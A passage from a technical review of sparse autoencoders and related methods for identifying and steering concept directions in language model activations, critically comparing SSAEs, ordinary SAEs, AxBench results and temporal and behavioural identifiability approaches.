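To test steering, Joshi and colleagues held out pairs that differ in a single concept and measured the cosine similarity between the learned steering vector and the pair's true activation difference. SSAEs generally had the highest similarity, with the largest advantages on BINARY(2,2) and CORR(2,1). The same was true on Pythia, where the advantage was largest on CORR(2,1) even though the SSAE and PythiaSAE had nearly the same MCC on that dataset.

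Elsewhere the paper describes the score as the similarity between the steered activation and the target activation. The two measures can give very different numbers. For example, if an activation has length 10 and the required change has length 2 at a right angle to it, the unsteered activation already has a cosine of 0.98 with the target, so a steering vector that does nothing would score well on the second measure.

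SSAEs have an advantage in such a test because they train on activation differences and the target is also one. The mean difference, which Li and colleagues found more effective than probe weights, has the same advantage but is not among the listed baselines. It would be hard to beat on LANG(1,1), where every pair changes only the language, but would be a more informative baseline on BINARY(2,2), where averaging can mix the two concepts.

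The researchers also tested whether a vector works outside the domain where the SSAE learned it. They took the English-to-French vector learned from occupation words in BINARY(2,2) or CORR(2,1) and applied it to the household objects in LANG(1,1). The SSAE's vectors transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This is encouraging, since a vector that encoded something specific to occupations should be less accurate on household objects. However, these datasets all consist of isolated words, so the change of domain is small compared with moving from word lists to conversations.

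Joshi and colleagues expect, based on their theory, that reliable steering in new domains requires identifiability. One successful transfer cannot show this, because the test measures similarity to a target and can miss side effects. A vector that also shifts formality slightly could still turn English household words into French ones.

The 2026 paper also compares steering at different layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model in the experiments, steered and target activations were most similar at the last of the 32 layers and almost as similar around layers 13 to 15. This suggests that SSAEs can be useful at middle layers too, though the experiment compared activations and not the text that the model would write.

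### Pronouns in generated text

In the 2026 paper, Joshi and colleagues also steered Gemma while it was generating text. They trained an SSAE on Bias in Bios, used the gender labels to find the decoder column most correlated with gender, and added that column to the last token's activation at Gemma's final layer. Prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced" mentioned professions that people often associate with men. They then counted gendered words in the continuations. The SSAE's vector shifted the text towards female pronouns at a strength of about 1, whereas GemmaScope's needed a higher strength.

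The printed examples show a gradual effect. For a prompt about a physicist working late, all three unsteered continuations used male pronouns. With steering at strength 1, one of the three used female pronouns, and at strength 2 all three did. At strength 5, one used male pronouns again and another switched to Japanese.

Counting pronouns would miss that some of the steered continuations are ungrammatical. At strength 2, the model continued "The physicist worked late in the laboratory to" with "her latest scientific breakthrough". At strength 5, it wrote that a chief executive walked into the boardroom and "herself in a glass cage". Final-layer activations directly determine the next word's probabilities, so adding a vector there can make "her" and "herself" more likely whether or not they fit the sentence.

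The early pronoun can then change the rest of the story. In the prompt about the startup CEO, she resigns, retires or otherwise leaves her job in nine of the twelve steered continuations, while the CEO leaves in none of the three unsteered ones. One possible explanation is that "announced her" leads naturally to "resignation", in which case the gender direction itself may not be at fault.

Strength is also a poor basis for comparing two vectors, because a vector that changes pronouns at a lower strength may disturb everything else more too. A fair comparison would match the two on their side effects. The file names in the generation log suggest that only one SSAE was used, trained with seed 0 on the dataset where the MCC varied most between seeds.

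### Wider codes steer better but score worse

Nobody knows how many concepts vary in real text, so Joshi and colleagues tested codes with more entries than concepts. The MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word-pair sets, and from 0.93 to 0.69 on TruthfulQA. However, the cosine similarity between steering vectors and their targets rose on all five datasets.

This fits poorly with the paper's argument that better identification should go with better steering. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that higher MCCs do not always correspond to better steering and that it is unclear whether the concepts in the wider codes are really more entangled. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main results. LANG(1,1) scores 0.76 with a wide code here but 0.91 in the table for Gemma, where the code is also wide. The two experiments probably use different models or definitions of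 MCC. The accompanying text refers to a dataset with 135 varying concepts that is missing from the paper's list of datasets, so some of this material may come from the earlier version.

The MCC could fall without any loss of identification. If the score compares two training runs, the columns for unused entries are arbitrary, so they will disagree and lower the average even when both runs have found the same useful directions. A concept may also split across several columns, each correlating with it less strongly than a single column would.

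Steering could also improve for reasons other than identifiability. A wider code has more columns to choose from, so one may happen to be closer to the target. It might also separate ordinary variation between words from the shared change in language, leaving a cleaner vector for French. Joshi and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by choosing columns on one set of pairs and testing them on another, and by reporting the MCC only for columns the code uses.

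The main experiments use wide codes, which steer better but score worse than narrow ones. The proof covers narrow codes, and its extension to wider codes relies on conditions that training does not meet.

### Can any two texts form a pair?

SSAEs would be most useful if pairs took no effort to collect. The 2025 paper suggests pairing social media posts with their replies. The 2026 paper suggests random pairs, but its language model experiments use word lists built for the purpose and existing benchmarks with explicit contrasting pairs.

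The number of varying concepts is limited to the dimension of the model's activations, which is 2,304 in Gemma and 512 in Pythia. Pairing texts at random from a large and varied collection could easily exceed this limit, because almost any concept can differ between two such texts.

Random pairing can even make the data less sparse. Suppose that a model represents 5,000 concepts and each is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others. A text then contains 50 concepts on average. A concept changes between two random texts if exactly one of them contains it, which has probability

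$$2\times0.01\times0.99 = 0.0198 ,$$

so an average pair has 99 changes. The difference contains almost twice as many concepts as either text, and the 5,000 directions cannot be linearly independent in 2,304 dimensions. For concepts measured on a continuous scale, such as formality, two random texts would almost never have exactly the same value.

Random pairs are more plausible in a narrow dataset, where most concepts are constant. Two random questions about French grammar have more in common than a recipe and a court ruling. A compromise would be to pair related texts, such as two drafts of the same document or a post and its reply. They share a topic and much of their content, so subtracting their representations cancels out more. The analyst would only need to know that most concepts had stayed the same, not which ones had changed.

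### Tests by other researchers

Joshi and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and do not claim that SSAEs are generally better than ordinary sparse autoencoders. They say they left out large-scale benchmarks by design because their contribution is theoretical. In the 2025 version, they called for tests on generated text and for a better way to handle concepts with several categories, such as language, than reducing them to pairs like English and French. The 2026 version adds the pronoun test but still relies on two-way contrasts.

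Mueller and colleagues ran the most informative outside test, although two of the six authors, Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar, also worked on the SSAE paper. They used the same two language models but a much larger dataset, with 382,459 generated sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They made two concept values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occur together increasingly often in the training data and checked whether each method still found them.

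SSAEs were among the best of the unsupervised methods, and their MCC stayed steady as the correlation rose. On Pythia, but not on Gemma, they beat sparse autoencoders trained on a large natural corpus. The results on the word pairs in the 2026 SSAE paper were nearly the opposite, with SSAEs clearly ahead on Gemma and marginally ahead on Pythia. Mueller and colleagues also found that probes were substantially better than any autoencoder until the correlation reached about 0.9, whereas in the SSAE paper probes trailed on all four word-pair sets.

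The SSAE's score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1, which Mueller and colleagues say its theory predicts. But if positive sentiment and science always occur together in the training sentences, and the pairs come from those sentences, then neither concept changes without the other. This violates the first condition of Proposition 2, so its guarantee does not apply. The steady score therefore suggests that the MCC did not measure very precisely how well the SSAE separated these two concepts.

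All the methods also spread each concept over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. The autoencoders therefore had not achieved permutation-scaling identifiability, which would put each concept in a single feature. As a result, steering with the best single feature may change only part of the intended concept.

No one appears to have replicated the SSAE results fully independently or tested SSAEs on a model larger than Llama-3.1-8B. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) also applies sparse autoencoders to activation differences, but to split conventional steering vectors into separate behavioural directions, some of which an engineer could then edit or remove. It cites Joshi and colleagues for the use of differences but is not designed to test their identifiability claim.

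A practical evaluation would also have to include methods that don't edit activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using AxBench, a benchmark for steering and concept detection. Prompting steered the models better than every other method they tried, and fine-tuning came second. Joshi and colleagues report no results on AxBench, so it is unknown whether an SSAE's vector can change a concept more reliably than an instruction in the prompt.

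## What ordinary sparse autoencoders guarantee

Most attempts to find concept directions without labels train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on single activations instead of on differences between them. SAEs can learn far more directions than an activation has dimensions, whereas the guarantee for SSAEs covers at most as many directions as dimensions. However, SAE directions are unique only under conditions on the angles between them, and in practice two training runs often learn different directions.

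### Codes that fit equally well

An ordinary SAE turns an activation $z$ with $m$ dimensions into a code with $K$ entries, and then reconstructs the activation:

$$\hat c = \sigma(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat z = W_d\,\hat c + b_d .$$

The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. The columns $d_1, \dots, d_K$ of $W_d$, each of length 1, form the dictionary. Researchers call a column together with its code entry a feature. Training minimises

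$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z - \hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat c\|_1 .$$

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest code entries.

Since $K$ is usually several times $m$, infinitely many codes reproduce any activation, and sparsity is the only criterion for selecting one. But the sparsest code can be wrong. In the earlier example where $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$, the sparsest code for a text with concepts 1 and 2 contains only concept 3.

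Statisticians know this problem as dictionary learning. Suppose that the dictionary is known, and that two codes $c$ and $c'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries produce the same activation. Their difference $h = c - c'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $W_d h = 0$. The restricted isometry property (RIP), a condition from signal processing that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply to SAEs, excludes this. For uniqueness it has to hold for every $h$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries:

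$$(1-\delta)\,\|h\|^2 \;\le\; \|W_d h\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|h\|^2 , \qquad \delta < 1 .$$

If $W_d h = 0$, the left-hand inequality forces $h = 0$, so the two codes are the same. When $\delta$ is small, any $2k$ columns are nearly orthogonal. The inequality also limits the damage from imperfect reconstruction. If both codes reproduce the activation to within $\epsilon$, then $\|W_d h\| \le 2\epsilon$ and

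$$\|c - c'\| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} .$$

The RIP is infeasible to check directly for a large dictionary, because there are more than $10^{96}$ ways to choose even 40 columns from 4,096. The coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, is much easier to compute. For any $2k$ columns, the matrix of inner products has ones on its diagonal and entries of absolute value at most $\mu$ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least $1 - (2k-1)\mu$. Codes are therefore unique whenever $(2k-1)\mu < 1$.

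Two nearly parallel directions violate this condition. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ stand for European French and $d_2 = (0.995, 0.1)$ for Canadian French. Their coherence is 0.995, so $1 - \delta$ is 0.005. A purely European text and a purely Canadian one have activations about 0.1 apart, so the point halfway between them is about 0.05 from each. Two SAEs with an error of 0.05 could therefore assign this point to different dialects. The bound gives $0.1/\sqrt{0.005} \approx 1.41$, which is the distance between the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An error of 0.05 leaves 0.25% of the squared length of these activations unexplained, while the TopK SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on the small language model Pythia-160M leave about 17% unexplained.

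Low coherence is also hard to achieve in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues use 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions. In any dictionary of that size, some pair of directions has an absolute inner product of at least about 0.033. The coherence condition can therefore guarantee unique codes for at most 15 active columns, but their SAEs use 40. The RIP may still hold at 40, because many small overlaps rarely all add in the same direction.

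When the dictionary is unknown too, the data must also vary enough in which columns are active together. Activations with a given active set lie in the subspace that its columns span. If two active sets share only column $i$, and the columns in the two sets are linearly independent, their subspaces intersect only in the line spanned by $d_i$. If French and formality were always active together, every subspace that contained either direction would contain the plane they span, so the subspaces would not determine either direction within that plane.

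### The amortisation gap

Even when an activation has a unique best code, an SAE may not find it. Traditional sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each activation, while an SAE learns one function that computes each code in a single step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

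Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, are enough to see it. They come from an example by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*:

$$d_1 = (0, 1), \qquad d_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right).$$

The code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ gives the activation $(0.17, 0.3)$, and no other nonnegative code with at most two active entries does. An encoder that takes inner products with the same three directions gets 0.3, 0 and −0.3. After ReLU the code is $(0.3, 0, 0)$, so concept 2 is missing.

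Other encoder weights would fix this case but fail on another. To see why, let $G = W_e W_d$, the matrix that maps a true code to the encoder's output before ReLU. Suppose the encoder correctly recovers every nonnegative code with at most two active entries.

- If only concept $i$ is active, with value 1, entry $i$ of the output must be 1, so $G_{ii} = 1$.
- If concepts $i$ and $j$ are both active with value 1, entry $i$ must still be 1, so $G_{ii} + G_{ij} = 1$ and $G_{ij} = 0$.

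This holds for every $i$ and $j$, so $G$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $K$. But $G$ passes through an activation with only $m$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $m < K$. Adding a bias doesn't help, because the encoder must also be correct when concept $i$ has other values, and this forces the bias to zero.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so an encoder must fail on some sparse codes but could succeed on nearly all those that occur in real text. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier theorems prove recovery with high probability for random codes if training starts close to the true dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

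Steering uses the decoder columns, but training fits those columns to the codes the encoder supplies. O'Neill and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data with 16 concepts, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When both the codes and the dictionary were unknown, sparse coding recovered the codes with an MCC more than 10% higher than the ordinary SAE's. Sparse coding and an SAE with a multilayer encoder both recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the ordinary SAE did.

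O'Neill and colleagues asked another language model to describe 500 GPT-2 Small features from each method, then to predict from each description where the feature would be active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for a multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, although it should have the smallest gap. They suspect that they trained it poorly. The experiment therefore favours multilayer encoders, but without a better-trained sparse coding model, it doesn't show that closing the gap makes features easier to interpret.

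### How many features recur across seeds

If activations determined the dictionary, and training reliably found it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights would learn the same features, possibly in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if both matchings paired it with the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

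Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% for an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The criterion is lenient for steering. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, and in the two-concept example an angle of that size was enough to turn the steering vector for French into an equal mixture of French and formality. Random directions in such a large space would almost never be this close, so a match shows that two features are related, but not that they would have the same effect on the model's text.

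Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with the penalty on absolute values than between TopK SAEs. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so an interpretable feature can depend on the random seed. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words.

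Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the loss function's many local optima. That would be a failure of optimisation, whereas identifiability fails when several dictionaries reach the best possible loss. Their measurements can't separate the two, although the effect of longer training points to optimisation. An engineer choosing a steering vector faces the same uncertainty either way.

### Conditions for an identifiable SAE

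Cui and colleagues study when an SAE recovers the true concepts. They simplify the SAE by omitting the biases and the sparsity penalty and by using the same weights for the encoder and decoder. In their original version of the three-direction example, all three concepts are active, with values $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$, and the SAE returns $(0.3, 0, 0)$. A better encoder could not recover the true values either. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every value gives $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$ and leaves the activation unchanged.

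They prove that the optimal SAE recovers the concepts and is unique in the limit where concepts are so rare that an activation almost never contains two. Language models are far from this limit. The average activation would have to contain only about 0.1 concepts for at most 5% of the activations with an active concept to contain a second one. Practical SAEs use dozens of features per activation.

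The theorem also requires that no two concept directions have a positive inner product. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $2m$ such directions, so the assumption excludes the very large dictionaries that motivate SAEs. At the limit of $2m$, uniqueness fails for an SAE with ReLU. For example, four concepts could have directions $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$. An SAE with these four columns reconstructs every activation perfectly, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$. So does an SAE with the columns rotated by 45 degrees. A sparsity penalty would rule out the rotation, but the loss that Cui and colleagues analyse doesn't include one. Allowing only one active entry would also restore uniqueness here.

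Nelson and colleagues do not rely on the limit of extreme rarity. They call an SAE identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data must give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign. They prove that a stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries permit two encoders that reconstruct equally well but activate different columns on some inputs. They also prove that an SAE is identifiable under four conditions.

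- The reconstruction error is small on almost every activation.
- The RIP holds for the columns active in any two activations that occur together in the data distribution, rather than for every conceivable set of columns.
- For every two columns $i$ and $j$, some two active sets share only $i$, and some two active sets have nothing in common although one contains $i$ and the other $j$.
- The sizes of the active entries vary continuously over some range.

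As the reconstruction error tends to zero, so do the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes.

They turned the theory into three changes to a TopK SAE. One allows negative code entries, so a single column can represent a concept and its opposite. Another penalises columns that are far from orthogonal and tend to be active together. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps, which narrows the amortisation gap. The table shows the results as the changes are added one at a time. Column similarity is the average absolute cosine between columns matched across two runs. Active-set overlap is the number of columns that both runs activate, divided by the number that at least one activates.

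| Version | Column similarity (synthetic) | Active-set overlap (synthetic) | Column similarity (Pythia) | Active-set overlap (Pythia) | Error (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative entries allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| With orthogonality penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

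On synthetic data built from random directions, all three changes together make the SAE almost perfectly reproducible, as the theory predicts. On Pythia, the same version reconstructs best but is the least stable of the four. Nearly all the improvement in reconstruction comes from allowing negative entries, and the penalty that the theorem motivates makes the SAE's own codes less stable. But when a separate sparse-coding algorithm computes the codes, the penalty raises the overlap from 0.398 to 0.472.

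Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Alternatively, real activations may not be exact sparse combinations of any 4,096 directions, in which case several dictionaries could approximate them about equally well. An error of 0.148 is too far from zero to tell from the theorem which explanation is right. The theorem also compares training runs only with each other, not with the true concepts, as does the score that Joshi and colleagues use to choose training settings.

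### SAEs against simple baselines

Stability would matter less if SAE features steered well without it. AxBench, where prompting beat every other steering method, tests how well they steer on 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of GemmaScope features, so each concept had an SAE feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 labelled examples per concept to train the supervised methods.

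The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Both scores are averages over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

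| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing features with labelled examples raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a good detector that selection by description had missed. But logistic regression on word counts, which doesn't use the language model's activations, scored 0.914. The better detectors did not steer better, and probes, whose weights are reading directions, had nearly the best detection score but the worst steering score in the table.

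*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a later paper, argues that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong features for steering. It gives each feature an input score, which measures how well the feature describes the texts that activate it, and an output score, which measures the feature's effect on the text the model writes. Few features score highly on both. After filtering by output score, SAEs were the best of the activation-based methods at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20.

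The output-score filter's advantage may depend on the setting. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared filters on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B by averaging the steering score as each filter discarded more concepts. Its own filter, in which a language model judges descriptions of both a feature's inputs and its effects, scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. This implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

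Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. This shows that an SAE contains some good steering vectors. The task in AxBench is harder because it requires a good vector for each concept on a list chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen also needed labelled data, and the AxBench results suggest that labels may be more useful for training a direction.

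### Running an SAE on a steering vector

Another use of SAEs is to explain a steering vector that someone has already computed, by encoding it and reading off the active features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, show why the result is misleading. For a pair of activations $z^+$ and $z^-$, the encoder gives

$$\sigma\big(W_e(z^+ - z^-) + b_e\big) , \quad\text{which differs from}\quad \sigma(W_e z^+ + b_e) - \sigma(W_e z^- + b_e) .$$

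If the two activations are equal, the right side is zero but the left side is $\sigma(b_e)$, so the encoder can activate features on a zero vector.

Mayne and colleagues observed this in practice with a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The vector was the mean difference in activations at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B over 340 pairs of answers that did or did not show corrigibility. When they encoded it with GemmaScope, the strongest feature had a value of 95.0, but the same feature had a value of 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The second strongest feature had a value of 36.3 for the steering vector and 35.9 for zeros.

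The steering vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the encoder's bias dominates. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because the bias compensates for a large component that activations share whatever the text. Subtracting activations to produce the steering vector removes that component, and rescaling can't restore it.

The code's entries also can't be negative, although a difference between texts includes decreases in some features as well as increases in others. Of the features that were active on either kind of answer, 51.2% were more active on the answers without corrigibility. Feature 14004 is one of them, so its entry for the steering vector should be negative, but the SAE sets it to zero. Instead, the SAE activates feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.82) and is rarely active on either kind of answer. An analyst would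 conclude that the vector adds feature 3517 when it actually removes feature 14004.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations separately and then subtracting the codes. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a similar order to clean up steering vectors. They encode each activation, keep the features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples, decode, and only then compute the mean difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the steering success rate from 38% to 46% for coordination with other AI systems and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. With 50 test prompts per concept, these are differences of one to five prompts. The best number of features to keep also varied by concept, so part of the gain may come from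 picking the best of four settings after seeing the results.

An SSAE avoids both problems that Mayne and colleagues identified by design. It trains on differences, so they fall within its training distribution, and its code can have negative entries.

### Geometry or variation between pairs

The two kinds of autoencoder require different conditions for their directions to be unique. For ordinary SAEs, the table uses those of Nelson and colleagues.

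| | Ordinary SAE | SSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | May exceed the number of dimensions | At most the number of dimensions |
| Angles between directions | Columns active in the same or two different texts are nearly orthogonal | Any angles, if the directions are linearly independent |
| What must be sparse | The concepts in each text | The changes in each pair, though half the concepts may change |
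| Variety | Some active sets share a single concept, and others share none | For any two concepts, some pair changes one without the other |
| Sizes | Vary continuously | Vary continuously |
| One-step encoder | Cannot find every code | Can find every code |

SSAEs need less variety than ordinary sparse autoencoders. The changed sets $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ were enough to identify three directions from pairs, but as active sets they would fail the condition of Nelson and colleagues because no two are disjoint. SSAEs also have no amortisation gap, because the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent and so a matrix can invert them.

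Nearly parallel directions remain a practical problem for SSAEs. The directions for European and Canadian French, 0.1 apart in the earlier example, are linearly independent, so the theorem covers them when reconstruction is perfect. With a reconstruction error of 0.05, an SSAE could confuse them as easily as an ordinary SAE. The proof doesn't need a condition on angles because it assumes no error.

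If more concepts vary in the dataset than there are dimensions, recovering their directions from differences becomes a dictionary-learning problem again. This problem is harder than dictionary learning on single activations, because a difference can contain twice as many concepts as either text. With 40 active concepts per text, unique codes for the differences would require the RIP for sets of 160 columns, compared with 80 for single activations. The one-step encoder would also have an amortisation gap. Pairs of closely related texts limit the number of varying concepts only if the whole collection is narrow, since a concept that changes in even a few pairs still needs its own direction.

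## Time order, labels and behaviour as other sources of identifiability

Both kinds of autoencoder ignore the order of their training examples, and standard training code even shuffles the activations. But the concepts at one token affect which concepts appear later, and these dependencies can help rule out wrong coordinates. Differences in how the model uses its concepts can also help rule them out. A few labels show which human concept each recovered coordinate represents.

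### Order in time

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, keep the activations in order and model how concepts influence one another. If $z_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and $c_t$ contains the concept values there, their model is

$$z_t = A c_t , \qquad c_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 1} B_\tau\, c_{t-\tau} + M c_t + \epsilon_t .$$

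The matrix $B_\tau$ contains the effects of concepts on concepts $\tau$ tokens later. For example, the word "appeals" in a court document makes "affirmed" more likely further on. $M$ contains the effects within a single token, which must not form a cycle. $\epsilon_t$ contains random shocks that are independent across concepts and tokens.

For a single lag, their Proposition 1 promises permutation-scaling identifiability under four conditions.

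- The concepts have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- Earlier concept values change the distribution of later ones in sufficiently varied ways.
- Direct dependencies are sparse, so that no concept has a neighbour that is also linked to all its other neighbours.
- Among the models that fit the data, the analyst chooses one whose network of dependencies has the fewest links.

The proof starts from an earlier theorem that, under nonlinear mixing, each concept can be recovered up to its own distortion. When the mixing is linear, that distortion can only be a change of scale.

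A rearrangement of the model casts doubt on this result. Write $B$ for the single lag and define $c' = (I - M)\,c$. Then

$$z_t = A(I-M)^{-1}c'_t , \qquad c'_t = B(I-M)^{-1}c'_{t-1} + \epsilon_t .$$

Suppose that French raises formality by 0.5 within the same token, and that each concept otherwise depends only on its own previous value. We can rearrange this model by replacing formality with "formality minus half of French", which makes the steering vector for French $a_{\text{French}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{formal}}$. The rearranged model has no effects within a token, but it fits every activation as well as the original.

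Only the number of links could distinguish the two models, and choosing the one with fewer links would pick the wrong model here. If we link any two concept values that remain dependent given all the others, the true model has nine links across three successive tokens and the rearranged one has eight. The variability condition is the one that fails. It concerns how the concepts at token $t-2$ affect the joint distribution of those at the next three tokens, but with a single lag they directly affect only those at $t-1$. No model with one lag can satisfy this condition as Song and colleagues state it.

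Time order is still useful because it lets an analyst predict each activation from the previous one by linear regression. The residual is $A(I-M)^{-1}\epsilon_t$, a linear mixture of independent shocks. If $A$ is invertible and at most one shock is Gaussian, linear ICA recovers the columns of $A(I-M)^{-1}$ up to order and scale. The concepts may be correlated, which ordinary ICA on single activations doesn't allow. However, steering along a recovered vector changes a concept together with its immediate consequences, as in the French example.

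Song and colleagues train a linear autoencoder with penalties on the reconstruction error, the absolute values of the estimated shocks, and the entries of $B$ and $M$. On synthetic data with up to 1,024 concepts, the autoencoder had an MCC of about 0.9. One nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another could not go beyond 16.

In this synthetic data, each concept raised the next one on the list by 0.5 within the same token. An analyst who recovered $c'$ instead of $c$ would get an MCC of about 0.87 if the entries of $c'$ were uncorrelated and had equal variance. We therefore can't tell from a score near 0.9 whether the method recovered $c$ or $c'$. A smaller test with three concepts is more reassuring, because the researchers compared the estimated matrices with the true ones and found a close match.

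Their main experiments on real text used Pythia-160M, 50 million tokens and lags of up to 20. Most of the examples have 3,072 learned concepts but only 768 activation dimensions, so the mixing matrix can't be invertible. To test whether the method finds known relations, the researchers chose legal texts, XML files and emails with predictable sequences. They scored each expected relation by dividing its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. The scores were 19.95, 8.63 and 2.66, compared with 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 for a regression on the features of an ordinary SAE.

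A sparsity penalty can raise this score on its own. If one coefficient in 400 is nonzero and the nonzero ones are all equal, each scores about 20. A regression with the same penalty would be a fairer baseline.

For steering, the researchers checked whether the learned code changes consistently from one word to the other in pairs such as "cat" and "cats". Within each of five categories, the average correlation between changes was above 0.86. They give no baseline for this figure, and consistent changes could still include an unwanted concept.

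The model also uses the same coefficients throughout a text. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that activations become "denser" as a text goes on, carrying more information. Fixed coefficients may not capture this change.

### Differences in behaviour

Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. In their running example, a language model reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer "yes" for lawyers and "no" for painters, and for middle-income occupations it is more likely to answer "yes" for men than for women. Grouping the biographies by the probability of "yes" gives four classes. The analyst knows the classes, but not that occupation and gender explain them.

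The method assumes that the probability of class $k$ is proportional to $\exp(w_k^\top c)$, where $c$ contains the concepts that affect the behaviour. For any two classes,

$$\log\frac{p(k \mid c)}{p(l \mid c)} = (w_k - w_l)^\top c .$$

This has the same form as the last layer of a language model, with behaviours in place of tokens, so the argument of Roeder and colleagues applies. An encoder that perfectly predicts the classes recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a constant, as long as the differences between the $w_k$ span all $d$ dimensions. Recovering $d$ concepts therefore takes at least $d+1$ classes. For example, refusing and answering a request are only two classes, so they identify at most one concept.

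To separate the concepts, Goyal and colleagues assume that each concept has a pair of classes such that changing that concept can move some examples from one class to the other, but changing any other single concept cannot. In the salary example, gender distinguishes the two middle-income classes. The training objective assigns each pair of classes a vector with one nonzero entry, and rewards the encoder if the encodings of some example from each class differ by that vector. They conclude in Theorem 2 that the encoder recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

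The word "some" makes this a weak constraint when concepts vary continuously. If one class contains all negative values of a concept and another contains all positive values, the two classes also contain examples that differ along a rotated axis. A rotated encoder can also satisfy the constraint, so the objective as written seems too weak to guarantee the result. But if gender takes only two values, any man and woman with the same middle-income score differ in gender alone, which rules out the rotation.

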